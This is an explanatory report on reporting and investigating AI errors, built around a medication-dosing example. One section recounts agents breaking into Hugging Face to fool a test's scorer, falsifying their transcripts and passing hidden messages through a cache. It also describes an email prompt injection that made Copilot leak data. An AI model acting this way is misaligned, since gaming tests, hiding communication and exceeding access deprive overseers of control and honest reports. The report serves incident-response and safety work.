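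Fear of blame depends on who caught the error. A pharmacist who corrects a wrong dose has done well, but a nurse who catches it at the bedside has to report that a pharmacist missed it. Even in a just culture, the nurse may not want to embarrass a colleague. Lawyers also worry that a report that includes their conversation with a chatbot could reveal a client's secrets.

Reporting also takes time. Reporting the new version's 60 errors would take five hours at five minutes each, or 15 minutes at 15 seconds each.

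### A report that takes 15 seconds

To get the time down that far, the software has to handle most of the reporting. When a pharmacist changes how often a patient takes a drug, or changes the dose by a factor of two or more, the assistant could open a short form. Smaller changes would go into the monthly count without a form.

| Part of the report | The methotrexate order |
|---|---|
| What the pharmacist states | "Wrong frequency", "caught before the patient took it" and "could have been fatal", each chosen from a list; an optional sentence on what looked wrong |
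| What the software attaches | The original order, the text the model received, the proposed and approved doses, and the versions of the model, the assistant and its instructions |
| What the software removes before a copy leaves the hospital | The names of the patient and pharmacist, the record number, exact dates and unrelated notes |
| Who receives it | The hospital's medication safety team in full; the application developer and a Patient Safety Organization without the removed details |

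The attachments would let the application developer find the fault without asking the pharmacist to diagnose it. If the original order contains "weekly" and the text the model received does not, the link to the hospital's records dropped the word. If both contain it, the developer can run the same text several times through both the assistant's modified model and the original foundation model. If the foundation model also keeps proposing a daily dose, its developer needs to see the report. If only the modified model does, the extra medical training is the likely cause.

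Removing too much detail would make the report useless. Some cancer treatments use methotrexate daily, so the developer needs to know that this patient had arthritis. But a rare diagnosis with an exact age could identify someone. The software could replace the age with a range, and a person at the hospital should read any free text before the hospital sends it. The simpler of the two American methods for de-identifying health records also removes exact dates, which is another reason to attach version numbers. The safety team would need the pharmacist's name only until it had asked any follow-up questions, as with NASA's reports from pilots.

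Nurses see errors that the pharmacist missed, so they also need a way to report them without opening the pharmacy's software. A code on the medicine's label could open the same form.

The lawyer's report can be even shorter. Anyone can check whether a case exists, so the false citation and the tool's name and version are often enough. A chatbot's feedback button should let the lawyer send these without the rest of the conversation.

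### Personal duty or protected right

A law could either require the pharmacist to file this report or protect a pharmacist who files it voluntarily. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend starting with mandatory reports for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary reports for lesser harms. They warn that broad reporting duties can discourage people from taking part or fill the system with poor data. Their warning is about AI reporting in general, but it seems especially apt for individual users, who have no compliance department.

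A personal duty to report suits false citations in court because opposing lawyers and judges look cases up, so a lawyer who stays silent risks being caught. Nobody looks up a corrected dose, so the chance of discovery in the earlier calculation is close to zero, and a penalty would have almost no effect. Authorities would mostly enforce the duty after a patient had died, when investigators searched the logs and found that a pharmacist had corrected the same error a month earlier without reporting it. The penalty would then fall on someone who caught the mistake, while a pharmacist who never noticed it would have broken no rule.

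The hospital could enforce the duty sooner by comparing its log of corrections with the reports it received. But the log already records the corrections, so the reports would add only the pharmacists' explanations, and people who write under threat of punishment tend to write as little as they can.

The best argument for a duty to report is that staff can cite it to a manager who would rather they kept quiet. A protected right to report could serve the same purpose if it let staff report directly to the developer or an independent body, stopped the employer from using the report against them, and overrode any contract that forbade it. As in aviation, it should not protect gross negligence. EU whistleblower law already covers people who report breaches of the AI Act, but an AI assistant can propose a wrong dose without anyone breaching the Act, so the law may not cover someone who reports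 a near miss.

However, a right to report doesn't give people a reason to do so, and Danish health workers seem to report little even though they also have a duty to report. The right would need to come with the 15-second form, and staff would need to see that somebody reads their reports.

For near misses, it is probably better to give the pharmacist a right to report and the hospital a duty to pass every report it receives to the application developer. When a patient is seriously harmed, it is reasonable to require the pharmacist to tell the hospital, which may need the information to treat the patient and to meet its own deadlines. A lawyer who practises alone has no employer to pass reports on, so a bar association or another independent body would have to offer a confidential way to report.

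## From a filed report to a safer system

The pharmacist's 15-second report about the methotrexate order helps nobody else until someone acts on it. The application developer has to read it, match it with related reports, decide how urgent it is, save the evidence and look for the cause. The developer then has to fix the fault, warn its other customers and check that the fix worked.

### Receipt, duplicates and severity

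Someone has to be responsible for handling incoming reports. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that whoever receives reports may not be able to act on them. It recommends appointing staff and agreeing procedures at the same time as creating any duty to report.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024 in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*. People reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services.

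One reason for the difference is that engineers had adapted many of the AI monitors from those used for other kinds of service. A monitor can easily detect a server that stops responding, but a fluent wrong answer produces no error message. People also raised fewer false alarms about the AI services than the monitors did (6.6% against 11.0%). However, engineers had to reassign 14.3% of people's reports because they went to the wrong team, compared with about 9% of the monitors' reports, which usually name the failing service.

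Only 14.5% of the serious incidents involved bad output, and the rest were slow services or failed deployments, so the 38.3% is not the share of wrong answers that people catch. It also leaves out failures that nobody noticed. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so monitoring may well have improved since.

Next, the developer should work out which reports describe the same event. If the pharmacist and a nurse both report the methotrexate order, the developer should merge the two reports. If another hospital reports the same error, that is a second event, and the developer should link it to the first without merging them. Mistakes here can badly distort the totals. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for American cases in 2025 in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, but only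 three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem.

The developer then rates how serious the event is. Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI has no standard way to classify severity, so two companies may rate the same event differently. At Microsoft, low-severity AI incidents took the longest to resolve because engineers often left them open. A near miss rated by the harm it did would also be classed as low-severity, so the developer should rate the methotrexate order by the death it could have caused.

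### The evidence an inquiry needs

The developer has to save evidence before it knows which evidence will matter. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, offer a guide by dividing the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent. They include its training data, the learning methods, its standing instructions and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects a model to its users and tools.
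- **Contextual factors** come from the particular use, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or missing information.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible mistakes in handling the task. The agent may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out its choice incorrectly. The term describes behaviour and does not assume that agents think like people.

One incident can involve all three. Suppose the scaffolding drops the word "weekly" from the order. The model then lacks information it needs, and it proposes a daily dose without flagging that this would be unusual for a patient with arthritis. Training the model to flag such doses might prevent this error, but only repairing the scaffolding would protect patients who take other weekly drugs.

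Ezell and colleagues match these causes to three kinds of evidence. They separate what belongs in every report from what companies should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

| Evidence | In the report | Kept for investigators | What it could settle in the pharmacy case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted extracts | Complete inputs, outputs and written reasoning, with times | Whether "weekly" reached the model |
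| System details | Exact versions, public documentation and non-sensitive settings | Training details, records of changes and secure access to the model | Whether an update introduced the error |
| Tool information | Each tool's name, version and functions | What the agent requested, what it received and any errors | Whether the hospital's records system supplied "weekly" |

Without this evidence, even a well-publicised flaw can remain partly unexplained. In 2025 researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public information that Copilot's filters had failed, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The model's written reasoning might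 help answer that, although such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its output.

Privacy limits how much of this evidence developers keep. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. If a hospital's safety committee took five weeks to pass on the methotrexate report, the model developer could already have deleted its copy of the exchange.

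Ezell and colleagues would let developers keep logs for longer when an investigation needs them or when the use is risky. But a hospital may want the developer to store nothing, because its data is very sensitive. A reasonable compromise is for the hospital's own system to save the full exchange when the pharmacist files the report, and to release it only for an investigation. Sidhu and colleagues note that privacy concerns remain even when logs are pseudonymised. Investigators can read the most sensitive material at the company.

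### Six days at OpenAI

Outside investigators did this after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the six days they spent on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers.

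This access changed the explanation of the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, written soon after OpenAI's first disclosure, says the agents broke in to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. An estimated 30–40% of the test's target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. They also worked on falsifying their transcripts because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them. A developer who knew only about the theft might hide the answers better but leave the impossible tasks in place.

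OpenAI had planned a two-day visit for the investigators. The first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of intrusion, and the investigators received a much larger set only on their third visit. They significantly revised their report after each return visit, so their account would have been much poorer if they had stopped after the original two days.

Even in the larger set, most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and about 7% contained commands or results that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on that model. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also could not test their explanations by running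 the internal model behind the other 95% of agents.

The agreement with OpenAI limited the inquiry to seven questions: which models took part, what they were instructed to do, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The inquiry did not cover how training produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse, how well the safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies were adequate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

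In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the inquiry explained the context and the agents' errors but left out most of the system factors, which OpenAI examined itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly exploited their environment when their proper tools were missing or broken, and sometimes received rewards for it. This may be the most useful finding for other developers, but Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it.

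OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it removed some details of how the internal model was trained and used. The investigators say the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, still objected to the terms and called for editorial independence and access like that of the NTSB. The comparison is fair, because American air accident investigators do not need an airline's permission to ask how it trained a pilot.

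### Correction, warning and checking the fix

Engineers under pressure often remove the symptom first. In Chen and colleagues' sample of serious AI incidents, faulty code caused 21.5%, but engineers resolved only 7.6% by changing code. They more often improvised or went back to an earlier version. That is sensible while customers are waiting, but it can leave the cause in place. If the pharmacy's application developer went back to the old model, total errors would fall, yet the link to the hospital's records might still drop "weekly". The developer should keep the report open until it has repaired the link.

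It also has to warn its other customers, which requires knowing who they are and which version each one runs. Gailmard and colleagues describe a similar effort, a pilot in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA told more than 7,600 organisations about weaknesses in their systems. The pilot led to the repair or containment of over three million weaknesses. AI has no comparable routine. Hugging Face disclosed its breach on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the case to argue for better information-sharing requirements.

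The same case shows why someone has to check the fix. On 26 June, agents gained full control of an internal store of software packages at OpenAI, and they were already using its cache to leave one another messages. OpenAI resumed its evaluations on 7 July, according to CyberScoop. The next day an agent set up a new message board in the same cache, and the attack grew out of it. OpenAI had not closed that channel in the meantime. It could have tested for this simply by trying to pass a message between two supposedly isolated agents.

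In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI promises stronger network and access protections for research. It also concludes that the guardrails it uses in production would have flagged the attack as unsafe, so part of the remedy already existed. In the pharmacy case, checking the fix would mean running the original order and other weekly prescriptions through the repaired assistant, then tracking whether pharmacists made fewer corrections.

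### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's September 2026 brief tries to make these steps more reliable for frontier developers. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation, or require developers to share the lessons routinely. The brief recommends that policymakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
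3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways to identify who is responsible for an agent
5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. test safe harbours that encourage early, candid reports
7. require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and make sure the whole industry learns the lessons.

The third and seventh would probably have made the most difference after the Hugging Face breach, because European authorities already knew about the breach. An investigator with legal powers could have examined the training and returned later to test the remedies.

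Such investigations are expensive, however. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided. OpenAI has disclosed more than 80 losses of control to California, and investigating each on the same scale would cost more than $32 million in credits alone. Most of those cases must have been far simpler, but a regulator would still need a rule for choosing which to investigate.

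The Frontier Model Forum disagrees with the first recommendation. It thinks voluntary sharing generally suits near misses better, because a broad reporting duty could bury serious reports and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. Its members would have to comply with the duty, so they have an interest in keeping it narrow, but the concern about volume is reasonable. Requiring a short notice and preserved logs, with a full report only on request, would address much of that concern.

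The brief is about frontier developers, so it would not cover the company that built the pharmacy's assistant. But its recommendations on preserving data and checking fixes would suit that company just as well.

### Why raw counts mislead

A regulator that receives twice as many reports as last year may want to know whether AI has become more dangerous. The total can't answer that, because

reports = uses × failures per use × share of failures reported

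Suppose hospitals use an AI assistant for one million prescriptions, it gets 0.05% wrong, and staff report a fifth of the errors. That makes 100 reports. The next year there are 1.5 million prescriptions, the error rate falls to 0.04%, and staff report a third of the errors. Reports double to 200, even though a prescription is now less likely to be wrong. Staff could have reported a larger share because of press attention, or because a new manager persuaded them they could be candid.

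Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate harm and use separately. They call a problem "escalating" if harm per use is rising while use holds steady or grows, and "mitigating" if use is growing but harm per use is not. When use is shrinking, a problem is "concentrating" if harm per use rises and "receding" if it falls. They leave a problem unclassified if the evidence is too weak.

They applied this to American chatbot users who sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a response as unwanted if it encouraged these or failed to discourage them.

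| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | Almost 10 times |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Estimated conversations with an unwanted response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Unwanted responses per 100 relevant conversations | 60 | 33 | Down 44% |

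The last row suggests that chatbots became safer per conversation, while the fourth shows that many more people were having such conversations. Someone who saw only the first two rows would conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous. A regulator would still have had good reason to act, because more people received a bad response in 2025 than in 2024.

The estimates are rough because Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots and had to assume the rate for 2024. Allowing for uncertainty, they gave "mitigating" a probability of about 59% and "escalating" about 10%, with the rest unclassifiable. Better figures would have to come from the companies, which know how often people use their products. Gailmard and colleagues also list missing base rates as a limit on what incident reports can show. The monthly figures suggested earlier for application developers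 would avoid this problem because they include the numbers of both prescriptions and corrections.

### Who should receive the reports

A regulator can demand missing evidence and order a correction, but companies may tell it as little as they can. They may tell more to an independent body without those powers, though that body depends on their cooperation, as METR did. An industry group has engineers who understand the fault and can use the information quickly, but it may serve only its members.

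The Frontier Model Forum runs the developers' agreement, described earlier, to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. In the pilot, only the Forum's six members exchange information, and they may use it only for safety and security. The Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" from the first year but doesn't describe them. It hopes to add other developers and share some information with governments. For now, neither Hugging Face nor a hospital would receive a warning through the agreement, and it would not cover a wrong dose.

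Gailmard and colleagues propose a central government office that would receive AI reports and pass them to the agency with the right expertise, such as the FDA for medical devices. Only the main AI developers would be required to report, and the list of events they must report could grow as the office gained experience. Where a suitable reporting system already exists, Gailmard and colleagues would extend it.

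This would give the pharmacist somewhere to send the methotrexate report if the application developer ignored it, but finding staff to read it would be difficult. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, when Amazon's investment in Anthropic was $4 billion. They suggest working with universities. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, the US government helped set up a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that still coordinates the repair of software flaws. A similar centre for AI could offer expertise and some distance from the regulator. Severe cases would still go to an authority that could compel answers.

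The recipient also has to decide what to publish. All 11 reporting systems in Gailmard and colleagues' survey give the public some access, though NASA's aviation system releases only anonymised reports. Public data lets outsiders find problems that officials miss. In one American project, for example, academic researchers identified serious drug reactions faster than the FDA did alone.

Publishing a complete report, however, can expose patients or explain an attack before anyone has fixed the flaw. The recipient could keep the logs confidential, warn affected customers at once, and publish a summary after the repair. For the missing "weekly", the summary could give, in a few lines, the fault, the affected versions, the number of prescriptions those versions had handled, and the date someone confirmed that the word now reaches the model.
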